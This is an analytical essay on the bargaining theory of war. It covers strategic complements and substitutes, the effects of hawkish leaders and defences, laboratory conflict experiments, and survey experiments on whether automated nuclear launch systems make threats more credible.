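In the example, each side is less inclined to challenge if it expects the other to do so. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to keep going only if the other swerves. Here a side is aggressive because it does not fear a challenge from the other. The actions are strategic complements if each side is more inclined to challenge when it expects a challenge, so that fear of the other side leads to aggression.

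A large first-mover advantage can turn the two sides' challenges from substitutes into complements. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and the side that moves first wins 85 per cent of the time instead of 60. The gain from challenging a side that does nothing rises only from 0.25 to 0.29, because the challenger could already claim nearly everything. But the gain from challenging a side that also challenges rises from 0.10 to 0.35, because a side that waited would have to concede almost everything or fight at very poor odds. Each side now gains more from challenging if it expects the other to challenge, and the chance of war rises from 34 to 44 per cent.

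This happens only if the cost of war is low enough. With square-root values, challenges are always substitutes once that cost exceeds about 0.21, whatever the first-mover advantage. It also requires each side to care more about keeping its own land than about taking the same amount from its neighbour. Baliga and Sjöström find that challenges are always substitutes if leaders see the territory as a single prize and would gamble to get all of it.

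Fear has a stronger effect when a hawkish move starts a war immediately, with no chance for the other side to concede. *Causes of War* analyses this case as the Hobbesian trap. Suppose that each side values its share in proportion to its size, war costs 0.1, and a surprise attack wins 80 per cent of the time. Each side also has a private cost of attacking, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.19 and 0.295. By the survey's formulas, a side attacks a peaceful neighbour only if this cost is below 0.2, as it is for about one side in ten. But sides with slightly higher costs then attack in case they are facing one of these, and others attack for fear of them, until every side attacks, although every side would have preferred mutual peace to the resulting war.

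In the trap, a small rise in the cost of war can make peace possible. If war costs 0.12 instead of 0.1, no side in the example wants to attack a peaceful neighbour, and peace can last if each side expects it to. Peace is still not guaranteed, because each side would attack if it expected to be attacked.

A government that mistakes one of these situations for the other may do the opposite of what would help. If fear is driving the conflict, looking tough makes the other side more dangerous, and reassurance can prevent a war. But looking weak invites a challenge if the other side is counting on its opponent to back down. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that extremists can start a conflict by spreading fear when actions are complements. When actions are substitutes, extremists can't do this, but pacifists can prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down.

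### Defensive systems and hawkish leaders

A missile shield or a border wall lowers the cost of war for one side only. During the Cold War, critics worried that protecting American cities would be destabilising because it would give the United States less reason to avoid war. Baliga and Sjöström show that a protected country also concedes less, so the other side has less to gain by challenging it.

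If the protected country's cost of war is low enough that it would fight before losing everything, only the second effect matters. A small reduction in that cost makes fighting and conceding less painful by the same amount, so the country is no more inclined to challenge. The other side can claim less and therefore challenges less often. The protected country benefits whether the actions are complements or substitutes.

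Suppose a country's cost of war is so high that it would concede everything. If protecting its cities lowers that cost only slightly, the other side can still claim just as much, and the only effect is to make the protected country more willing to challenge. When the two sides' actions are substitutes, as Baliga and Sjöström think they were in the Cold War, the other side responds by challenging less. When they are complements, the other side challenges more, and the protected country may end up worse off than if it had left its cities exposed.

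Even a defence that works as intended can make war more likely. In the earlier example, with a first-mover advantage of 0.1 and a war cost of 0.8 for each side, a shield that lowers A's cost to 0.5 raises the share of the time A challenges from 50 to 58 per cent and lowers B's from 50 to 48. The chance of war rises from 25 to 27 per cent. At lower costs the effect reverses. If war costs each side 0.3 and a shield lowers A's cost to 0.1, B challenges slightly less often, A challenges about as often as before, and the chance of war falls by about half a percentage point.

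The same reasoning applies to a hawk, a leader who minds war less than the country does. Baliga and Sjöström mention handing decisions to such a leader as an alternative to building defences. On their account, a hawk helps the country if its opponent would otherwise expect large concessions or can be frightened into holding back. A hawk does harm if the country would concede everything anyway and its opponent already fears an attack.

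A government that values territory more does not always act like one that minds war less. Building settlements on disputed land gives a government more to fight for, but also more to lose in a war, since it might lose all of the land. Baliga and Sjöström find that if the cost of war is low, settlements can make the government more willing to give up part of the land to save the rest, which encourages the other side to challenge.

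### Whose cost rises, and what is hidden

A higher cost of war makes a state more careful about provoking a fight and readier to give way if someone else does. In the example with a hidden cost, A makes the demand, so a higher cost for A only makes A more careful, and a higher cost for B only makes B readier to give way. If A's cost is 0.1 and the upper limit on B's possible cost rises from 0.2 to 0.4, A's demand rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and the chance of war rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent. A higher cost of war can also lead to more war when both sides challenge.

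If A's cost also doubles, to 0.2, the chance of war returns to 25 per cent. In this example, that chance depends only on the ratio of A's cost to B's highest possible cost, so a weapon that doubled the damage to both sides would not change how often they fought.

The chance of war also depends on how B's cost rises. Suppose B's cost goes up by a known 0.05, so it lies between 0.05 and 0.25, while A's stays at 0.1. A can now demand 0.65 without any risk, and it has more to lose by asking for more. It demands 0.675, and the chance of war falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent. If A's cost also rises by 0.05, A demands only 0.65 and there is no war. Cost increases that both sides know about therefore tend to make war less likely, while a wider range of possible costs encourages A to risk war.

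If A knows B's cost of war, and only A can make a binding demand, there is no war, however much war would cost. When both sides can commit themselves, they may fight, but the cost of war need not affect how often they do. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the frequency of war depends only on how reliably each side can commit itself, as long as trying to commit costs little. In Jackson and Morelli's model, where countries choose their arms beforehand, a high enough cost of war does bring lasting peace.

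Hidden costs need not cause a war if a mediator chooses the terms. The mediator could propose 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and both would accept whatever B's cost was, because war would give each the same share on average, minus a cost. This works even if the costs of war are very small. But A gets 0.6125 on average by making its own demand, so it has little reason to invite a mediator.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, find that uncertainty about the other side's cost of fighting can be relatively harmless in peace talks, but that uncertainty about its strength makes a peaceful outcome much harder to guarantee. Suppose that B would win 60 per cent of the time if strong and 30 per cent if weak, and that A thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B is strong. A strong B will not accept a small share. If claiming to be strong were enough to get a large share,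 a weak B would claim it too, and A would rather fight than give a large share to an opponent that is probably weak. Only some risk of war can discourage a weak B from claiming to be strong.

When B's strength is hidden from A, costlier war does make peace easier. A formula in *Causes of War* implies that no way of negotiating can guarantee peace in this example unless the two sides' costs of war add up to at least 0.225. If war costs each side 0.1, the chance of war is at least 4 per cent under any procedure. If it costs each side 0.05, the chance is at least 16 per cent, and this minimum approaches 25 per cent as the costs approach zero. When war is costly enough, A is willing to give every B the share that a strong B would insist on, so a weak B gains nothing by pretending to be strong.

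Fearon's reading of the historical record suggests that leaders pay more attention to an opponent's willingness to fight than to its hidden strength. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders would sometimes conclude from an opponent's refusal to back down that it was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, but leaders very often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight.

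## Whether hawkishness and commitment win concessions in practice

A state that gives in to a hawkish leader rarely reveals what it would have conceded to a milder one, so it is hard to tell from historical records how much hawkishness increases concessions. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the prize and the cost of fighting and record every offer, including those that prevent a fight. But the subjects are students rather than governments, and they play for only a few dollars, so evidence about real leaders and threats also matters.

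### Paying to avoid a fight

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, recruited 104 students at an American university and had pairs of them compete for a prize worth 60. In the basic version, each player chose how much to spend, lost that money win or lose, and won with a probability equal to their share of the total spending. Players who cared only about money should each have spent 15 and gained 15 on average. In a second version, one player could first offer the other a payment not to compete, and accepting it was binding. An offer of 15 should have been enough, since it matched what the other player could expect to gain by competing.

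Fighting turned out to be much more expensive than that. In the basic version each player spent 29.3 on average, about half the prize, which left a gain of less than 1. Almost any division would have been better than fighting. When binding payments were possible, offers averaged 26.2, far above 15, but responders still refused 32.5 per cent of them. The refused offers averaged 23.3, while players who fought in this version gained only about 3.5.

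Responders as a group benefited from being hard to satisfy. They accepted about one in six offers of up to 20, about two thirds of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. At these rates, a proposer who offered 15 would earn about 11 on average, and one who offered 30 about 22. By the same rough calculation, responders earned about 20 on average and proposers about 23, whereas the theory predicts 15 for responders and 45 for proposers.

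An individual responder gained nothing by refusing. The players were anonymous and had a new partner in each of the 30 rounds, so the next proposer could not know who had refused before. A responder who refused typically lost about 20, and the benefit went to everyone who later played that role. The result fits the argument that toughness benefits a person only if others can see it.

Some of these players seem to have liked fighting. Those who refused most often as responders also tended to make the lowest offers as proposers. Kimbrough and Sheremeta mention earlier experiments in which people spent money to win contests with a worthless prize. Players who like fighting resemble the leader who wants glory in Jackson and Morelli's model. But people also turn down unequal offers in experiments where refusing doesn't lead to a contest, so resentment may explain many of the refusals.

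In a third version, the responder could take the payment and fight anyway. Proposers made an offer more than two thirds of the time, although self-interested proposers should offer nothing when the responder cannot commit to keeping the peace. The average offer, including zeros, was 11. Only 14 per cent of pairs avoided a fight, compared with 68 per cent when acceptance was binding. The payments still reduced how much pairs spent on fighting. Responders who accepted a payment and then fought spent 22.9 on average, compared with 28.6 for those who refused one.

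### When fighting becomes cheaper

Because Kimbrough and Sheremeta's players chose their own spending, the experiment does not show what happens when fighting becomes cheaper. Abbink, Dong and Huang varied the cost directly in *Preventive Wars* (2022), using a game built on Fearon's case of shifting power. In each of two stages, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player can accept or fight. A fight cancels any earlier agreement, and the winner takes all 20 tokens. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30 per cent chance in the second.

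Students at Nanjing Audit University played 20 rounds with changing partners. For 80 of them, fighting cost each side 5 tokens. For 40 it cost 1 token, and for another 40 it cost 9.

| Cost of fighting to each player | Declining player's expected gain from fighting at the first stage | Share who fought at the first stage | Share who fought after an offer of all 10 tokens | Declining player's average earnings | Rising player's average earnings |
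|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 71.8 per cent | 65.2 per cent | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 56.6 per cent | 46.8 per cent | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 7 | 26.8 per cent | 7.8 per cent | 9.0 | 5.8 |

Lowering the cost of fighting led to much more fighting but hardly changed offers, which rose towards the maximum of 10 at every cost. The declining player earned more when fighting cost less, but the extra earnings came from fighting, which paid better, rather than from concessions. The averages imply that declining players who accepted the first offer ended up with roughly 9 to 10½ tokens whatever the cost.

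The rules of the game made any other result unlikely, though. The first offer could not exceed 10 tokens, and the rising player could not commit in advance to its second offer. When fighting was worth 15 tokens to the declining player, the rising player could not credibly offer that much. The cost of fighting also changed for both players at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that low costs of fighting lead to war when there is a commitment problem, but weak evidence about how much a threatened side would give up if it could be sure of peace.

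Of the three costs of fighting tested, the middle one led to the largest average losses. Out of 20 tokens, a pair lost on average 1.5 when fighting cost each player 1, 6.1 when it cost 5, and 5.2 when it cost 9. At a cost of 5, fights were expensive but still common.

The results at a cost of 9 are the best evidence in this experiment that willingness to fight can win concessions. A declining player who cared only about money should have accepted 7 tokens. Many fought unless they got 10, and the rising players learned to offer 10, after which fighting almost disappeared. The declining players averaged 9 tokens, even counting the early fights. Abbink and colleagues suggest that the declining players fought at a loss to teach the other side a lesson.

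But 10 tokens is half of what the two players could share, so the declining players may have been insisting on fairness. Fairness cannot be the only reason, because only about a third of them were satisfied with an even split when fighting cost 1 token. Most people wanted an even split only when they could not expect to get much more by fighting.

### Binding offers, conversation and bluff

Abbink and colleagues also let 70 students play a version in which the rising player could bind itself to its second offer, with the cost at 5. This removed the commitment problem, so in theory there should have been no fights, but the share of declining players who fought at the first stage fell only from 56.6 to 44.3 per cent. In 42 per cent of cases the rising player still offered less in total than the 11 tokens a fight was worth to its opponent. In others it offered more than it needed to. As a result,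 the declining player's earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8, while the rising player earned no more than before.

That is a commitment to keep the peace. The side that could commit took much less than the theory allows, as in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, where responders could bind themselves to refuse low offers. A government might press its advantage harder than a student in an experiment would.

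Conversation worked better than binding offers. When the two players could exchange messages for two minutes before each round, the rate of first-stage fights fell to 28.9 per cent, almost as low as when the cost of fighting rose from 5 to 9. Many pairs agreed on an even split, either 10 tokens and then nothing or 5 each time. An opening offer of 5 tokens failed 66 per cent of the time without conversation and 31 per cent with it. This is consistent with Fearon's point that announcements of resolve are worthless, because these players had no private information about strength or costs to misrepresent. Their difficulty was agreeing on a division and trusting each other to keep to it.

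Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested whether people gain by pretending to be obstinate. Their laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's model included bargainers who never moved from a fixed demand. Ordinary participants imitated these bargainers, as the theory predicts.

An opponent who can walk away has less reason to tolerate a bluffer who pretends to be inflexible. *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* (Heggedal, Helland and Våge Knutsen, 2022) reports an experiment that compared bargaining with and without an alternative to agreement, and with and without computer players that never changed their demand. When these computer players were present, the alternative sharply reduced both bluffing and delay, even though it was worth too little to affect bargaining between two ordinary players. It had this effect only when participants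 held similar beliefs about how common obstinate players were. For a threatened state, fighting a war it can bear is one such alternative, so a target that would lose less in a war should also be better protected from bluffers.

### Presidents raised in the South

If hawkish leaders win concessions, countries led by them should do better in disputes. But countries may choose hawks because they expect trouble. Dafoe and Caughey (2016), in *Honor and War*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing American presidents by where they grew up. About a third grew up in the South, where, according to a large body of research, people care more about their reputation for standing firm. A president's childhood home has no obvious connection with the disputes that arise decades later, so it is a better basis for comparison than a president's stated views.

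The study covers international conflicts from 1816 to 2010. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. Dafoe and Caughey compared similar cases and found that other features of Southern presidencies did not seem to explain the pattern.

Backing down after a threat is worse for a leader who cares about honour, so caring about honour works partly like a commitment to attack. In the running example, if A's cost of war is 0.3, war is worth 0.3 to A and the status quo is worth 0.4. An ordinary leader whose threat failed would back down. A leader who also lost 0.15 from the humiliation would get only 0.25 from backing down, less than the 0.3 from war, and would fight. This makes the leader's threat credible even if both leaders dislike war equally, so caring about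 honour is not quite the same as minding war less.

The larger number of victories fits the case for hawks, but the ratios don't distinguish concessions won without war from victories won through a long use of force. They also don't show whether the victories were worth the losses. Nor do they show how likely victory was, since a tripling could mean a rise from 5 to 15 per cent or from 20 to 60.

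The comparison also rests on little more than a dozen Southern presidents, each of whom brought other traits to office. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-10* (2019) pointed out that political scientists have at least four explanations for Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam: he was a Southerner, he thought most threats came from external aggression, he had served in the military with little combat experience, and he adjusted his behaviour closely to what others thought of him. Each explanation has a study behind it, and we can't tell from one president which trait mattered. The evidence that a Southern upbringing has an effect is stronger than this example, since it compares many disputes under many presidents, but how much of that effect comes from honour remains uncertain.

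### Reputations for madness

President Nixon hoped that North Vietnam would make concessions if it thought he was capable of anything. Roseanne McManus tested this "madman theory" in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. She found that the reputation generally made leaders less able to deter challenges. In crises it sometimes hurt them too, but could help under certain conditions.

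The bargaining models suggest why. Opponents are more likely to believe the threats of a leader who might attack for no good reason, but less likely to believe that leader's promises. An opponent concedes because it expects peace in return, so it has little reason to concede to a leader who may attack anyway. Jackson and Morelli's example of the hawk who would take a large payment and then attack shows the same problem. A leader who seems obsessed with one piece of territory is in a better position to win concessions, because getting that territory might satisfy them.

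McManus provides weaker evidence of causation than the study of Southern presidents, because leaders may gain a reputation for madness by taking risks or behaving badly in disputes. The reputation can therefore be a result of conflict as well as a cause of it.

### Why weak states refuse strong ones

Powerful states often fail to get everything they demand from weak ones, even though they would probably win a war and lose little in it. Todd Sechser compiled 210 threats from between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. More than half failed to secure full compliance, although the states making them were typically much stronger than their opponents.

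In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that weak states refuse a strong challenger's demands partly because they expect further ones, as Finland did in 1939. Giving in would show that they can be pressured, and a strong challenger is able to demand more. The challenger could overcome this reluctance by asking for less or offering something in return, but it may not know how much the target worries about its reputation.

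Smaller losses from war can make this problem worse. Suppose that in the running example the land B would concede is strategically valuable, and handing it over raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A will later demand a share of 0.65, leaving B with 0.35. War now is worth only 0.3 to B, so B concedes. If A loses nothing by fighting, it will later demand 0.75, leaving B with only 0.25. B then does better to fight at once, so A's greater willingness to fight has prevented the concession.

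A challenger that would lose little by fighting may fail to win concessions if the target expects more demands and the challenger cannot credibly rule them out. A payment that settles the matter permanently is still worth making. Repeated dealings do not always lead to refusal. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, pairs who stayed together for all 20 rounds fought at the first stage 37.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent when partners changed. However, declining players in the fixed pairs were more likely to fight if they had fought before.

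Another, simpler explanation for the high failure rate may be that strong states ask for a lot. In the earlier example of an opponent with a hidden cost, the challenger for whom war costs nothing is refused half the time, yet it does better on average than a more cautious challenger whose demands always succeed.

### Drones and other cheap force

Amy Zegart's *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020) argues that armed drones can make a state's threats more convincing because they let it attack without risking its pilots. A threat to bomb for years is easier to believe if the state can continue almost indefinitely without casualties turning its public against the war. Traditional accounts of signalling imply the opposite, since a government that risks nothing shows little about how much it cares. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and concluded that costly signals were less credible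 than theorists assume, and that drones could demonstrate resolve in new ways.

The officers gave opinions about threats in a survey, and none had to decide whether to concede anything. Their answers are still useful because officers advise the governments that make such decisions. The answers are evidence against the idea that a threat is believed only if making it requires a sacrifice.

In the wargames in Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), participants with military and national security experience responded less forcefully when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with a crew. This is reassuring about escalation, but it makes drones less useful to a government that wants to use them as a commitment, because an opponent can destroy one without expecting much retaliation. A drone therefore commits a government less than the small force Schelling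 described, which its government could not abandon.

The two findings are compatible, since one is about whether a state will keep attacking and the other about whether it will escalate after a loss. In the bargaining model, a low-cost attack also needs a high enough chance of success to make the threat credible. Suppose A holds 0.4 and a ground war would cost it 0.3, leaving the war worth only 0.3. A's threat to start one is not credible. If a drone campaign has a 45 per cent chance of success and costs A 0.02, it is worth 0.43, slightly more than A already holds. A's threat is now credible, but when B makes the offer it concedes only 0.03. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, the campaign is worth 0.38 and B concedes nothing. Staying power matters mainly because a longer campaign may be more likely to succeed.

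### Concessions that leave no record

These records may miss the most effective threats, because the target gives way before anyone has to make them. Suppose a hawkish leader and a mild one each face 100 opponents. Eighty of the hawk's opponents concede without being threatened. The hawk threatens the other 20, who are the most determined, and five give in. The mild leader gets no concessions without a threat, threatens only the ten opponents who look weakest, and succeeds with six. The hawk wins 85 concessions and the mild leader six, but a record of threats would show a success rate of 25 per cent for the hawk and 60 per cent for the mild leader.

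Leaders also adjust their demands based on what they know of an opponent, as War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* points out. A state with a reputation for firmness may face only challengers who have good reasons to persist, while one with a reputation for weakness may face larger demands. Once a crisis begins, troop movements and diplomacy give both sides newer information, so reputation can seem unimportant even if it determined whether the crisis happened. Speaking about the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina's foreign minister referred to a long history that began with the Suez Crisis of 1956. Comparing only crises that happened would miss how such a history affects a government's decision to start one.

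Dafoe and Caughey built their theory to allow for this kind of selection, and laboratory experiments avoid most of it because they include pairs who settle as well as pairs who fight. The studies support the claim that readiness to fight can improve a side's terms but also leads to more fighting. They give less support to the claim that a side wins larger concessions when it has less to lose from fighting.

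## Whether automated attack makes a threat more credible

A government that has made a public pledge or mobilised its army still has to decide whether to go to war if the other side refuses its demand. A computer could remove that choice by attacking as soon as the other side refuses, even if the leader would by then prefer to back down. If its opponent believed that the attack was automatic, even the state with a cost of war of 0.3 in the running example could raise its share from 0.4 to 0.7.

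Research on automated threats has mostly been about nuclear weapons, because nuclear threats are the ones leaders have the strongest reasons not to carry out. If an opponent has a second-strike capability, meaning it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, attacking it would be close to suicide, so a threat to do so over a piece of territory is hard to believe.

### From the doomsday machine to Perimeter

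Schelling's answer to this problem was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state may not be able to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war, but it can do things that make one more likely. He compared this to two climbers roped together, neither of whom can credibly threaten to jump, though one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. The film *Dr. Strangelove* shows an extreme version of the idea, a doomsday machine that responds automatically to a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union and that nobody can switch off.

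The Soviet Union did build a less extreme system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once an operator activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. On most accounts, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority, but a person still had to decide whether to launch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

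Perimeter also solved a different problem from the one a threatener faces, because the doubt was more about whether the Soviet Union would be able to retaliate than whether it would want to. An enemy might have hoped to escape retaliation by killing the Soviet leaders before they could give an order. Automated retaliation makes a first strike less attractive and so helps a state keep what it has, but it does not win concessions. To win concessions, a state has to make the launch depend on something other than an enemy's attack, such as the refusal of a demand.

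A state can blur this distinction by seizing land first and then threatening anyone who tries to take it back. It can call this deterrence because it only asks others not to act. Fearon's bargaining game assumes that a state that seizes a share this way cannot retreat, and an automated system is one way to make retreat impossible.

### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation helps with a threat of this kind. They argue that other ways of committing a leader to attack, such as public threats or giving launch authority to junior officers, still require a person to decide to use the weapons. A computer will launch regardless of the consequences unless it is programmed to take them into account. They therefore predicted that people would find an automated threat more credible and be more willing to give in to it, and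 they registered these predictions before collecting their data.

Participants read about a crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that a computer system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

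Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times, twice with samples of the public and once with members of parliament (MPs). Each person in the public samples read only one of these two versions. The MPs read both, in random order, because there were few of them.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
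|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a launch if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39 per cent in both versions) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first public sample, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. But 42 to 47 per cent supported military action that would cross Putin's line. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to make Russia seem more menacing and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. It did none of these things, possibly because any explicit nuclear threat already had a large effect.

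*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports how participants responded when Putin gave only a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs then put the chance of a nuclear launch at 34.3 per cent on average. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised this to 38.5 per cent, and automating the threat raised it only to 39.1, so most of the gain in credibility among MPs came from making the threat explicit.

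The nine-point fall in MPs' support for military action also looks smaller in the underlying data. It is a net change of about ten people, and it comes from sorting answers on a seven-point scale into support and non-support. On the full scale, automation moved the average MP's answer by 0.18 points, compared with 0.39 points for making the vague warning explicit.

### What backing down would achieve

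The result for MPs does not fit the theory well. The theory predicts that automation makes people back down by convincing them that a launch is more likely, but the MPs became more willing to back down without thinking a launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can reason with it, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for retreating. The second explanation fits the bargaining models better, because a leader who can retreat without much embarrassment is less committed to fighting.

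A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes an attack less likely. In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch after a NATO attack by about 12 points, but it also raised the perceived chance of a launch by mistake, without any NATO attack, by about 13. Because the two increases are nearly equal, backing down would reduce the perceived danger by no more than it would without automation.

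The same is true of the MPs. By the averages in the earlier version, they thought holding back would lower the chance of a launch from 38.5 to 26.3 per cent (about 12 points) if Putin was in control, and from 39.1 to 28.2 per cent (about 11 points) if a computer was.

Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of accidents may still help the side making the threat, because a frightened target wants the crisis to end. That depends on whether Russia would switch the system off once the target backs down. If Russia would leave it on to protect its hold on Estonia, backing down would not remove the risk of an accident.

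### From a survey to a government

No state has openly made an automated nuclear threat to win a concession, so there are no historical cases to compare with the experiments. The nearest parallel is the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping India would accept this because Pakistan had nuclear weapons. The attempt failed, but Pakistan kept its weapons under human control, so the case provides little evidence about automation.

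Some evidence supports taking the survey answers seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which politicians and other elites generally responded as the public did. They also cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. A government can give in more easily when the public would rather give in.

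But few of the 117 MPs would take part in the actual decision. A prime minister would have secret intelligence, military advice and allies to consult, and would be deciding about real deaths. The government would also have to consider what Russia might demand next, which could make it more or less willing to give in than the MPs were. Only British people took part, while NATO's response would depend on several governments.

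The survey also let participants choose only between attacking and holding back. A threatened government could instead make a commitment of its own. In the earlier version of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a target could publicly declare in advance that it will not give in to nuclear threats. This might discourage the threat, but if the other side has already switched on its system, the two are like Schelling's negotiators whose letters cross in the post. If both sides had automated their responses, neither could back down.

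### Proving that the system is real

The most difficult question for a target is whether the system is on, and the participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed it was. A real target would have to find this out for itself. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that verification would be extremely hard, because a state would not show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it, and an outside observer cannot see how autonomous a weapon is.

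An automated system is dangerous to have, but a state benefits when its opponents believe it has one, so it has a strong reason to claim one falsely. It could make the claim more convincing with a demonstration or with public statements that would embarrass its leaders if they proved false. Schwartz and Horowitz think opponents would be more likely to believe the claim if it came from a state that was losing a war or from an autocrat known not to trust the army.

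However, the target does not have to be certain that the system is real. Suppose that A's cost of war is 0.3 and B's is 0.1, and that A will back down after a refusal if its system is a bluff. B now holds 0.6 and expects 0.3 from a war. If B thinks there is an even chance that the system is real, refusing is worth 0.45 to B. A can therefore demand 0.55, which gains it half as much as it would if B were certain the system was real.

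With nuclear weapons, a much smaller chance could be enough. If B values a nuclear war at −10, as bad as losing the disputed good ten times over, B would rather give up everything it holds than face a 6 per cent chance of one. But if many states bluff and B thinks that one such claim in 200 is true, A can win only about 0.05 of the good.

This calculation probably overstates how effective nuclear threats are. If a few per cent chance of a launch were enough to make targets give in, nuclear powers should have won many concessions. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Targets may think the chance of a launch is close to zero, or they may refuse because they expect giving in to bring more demands.

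B also has to believe that A cannot switch the system off. After a refusal, both sides would want A to cancel the launch, just as everyone in Schelling's house sale has a reason to cancel the buyer's bet. If A's leader has a secret override, a human still makes the final decision. The first survey told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make that decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this sentence out of the later surveys because a real system might well have an override. In the second public sample, automation no longer had a significant effect on willingness to back down. The possibility of an override could have weakened the threat, but the difference between the two surveys could also be due to chance.

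### The risk to the threatener

An automated system can also start a war that neither side wants. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. A fully automated system would have no officer to make that judgment. Developers of a machine-learning system would also have to train it on simulations, because there are no records of real nuclear wars.

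Suppose that A holds 0.4 and will get 0.7 if its automated threat succeeds. A gains on average by switching the system on only if

chance of war < 0.3 / (0.7 − value of war to A)

The chance of war here includes a launch by mistake as well as a launch after B refuses.

| Value of war to A | Highest chance of war at which A still gains |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (the conventional war in the running example) | 75 per cent |
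| −1 | 18 per cent |
| −10 | 2.8 per cent |
| −100 | 0.3 per cent |

If A has to leave the system on for ten years to keep what it has won, the yearly risk can be only about a tenth of these figures. At a value of −10, A could accept no more than one mistaken launch in about 350 years. Early-warning systems produced several false alarms during the Cold War alone. Demanding more does not help much, since even winning the whole good would raise the limit at −10 only from 2.8 to 5.5 per cent.

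The risk that B refuses matters at least as much as the risk of a mistake. Even with a system that never failed, A would need to be more than 97 per cent sure that B would give in. A could not be that sure from the survey results, since over 40 per cent of the first public sample were ready to cross Putin's line. A threatener that did this calculation would prefer a system that looked automatic but let it call off the launch. A target that realises this has good reason to doubt that the system is automatic.

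A desperate leader might accept more risk. If A is about to lose the 0.4 it holds, the limit at −10 rises to 6.5 per cent. A leader who expects to be killed after a defeat may also think nuclear war would be little worse, and the leader's limit is then far higher than the country's. This is an extreme form of the hawkish bias in Jackson and Morelli's model.

Hacking adds to the danger because an outsider could trigger the system to start a war between two enemies, or the target could disable it and safely refuse the demand. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. A state that automates its weapons to appear more threatening may therefore give its opponent a reason to strike first.

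Judging by the table, automation would be more tempting with conventional weapons. The state in the running example would gain from an automated conventional threat even if it led to war half the time. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test such threats, leaving them to later research. But automation is less necessary for conventional threats, because opponents already find them easier to believe.

### Whether states would give up the decision

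Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, because political leaders trust their own judgement and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Autocrats are even less inclined to share power, and China's command system reserves the decision for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Singer also thinks that armed forces have little need for automated nuclear launch. They want AI to find moving targets quickly, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

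Singer's argument is persuasive about ordinary circumstances, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from commitment. Giving up control would impress an adversary because leaders are so reluctant to do it. Singer's reasons are weakest for a leader who is losing a war and has no better option. Published Chinese requests also cannot show what a government might build in secret or what another country might do.

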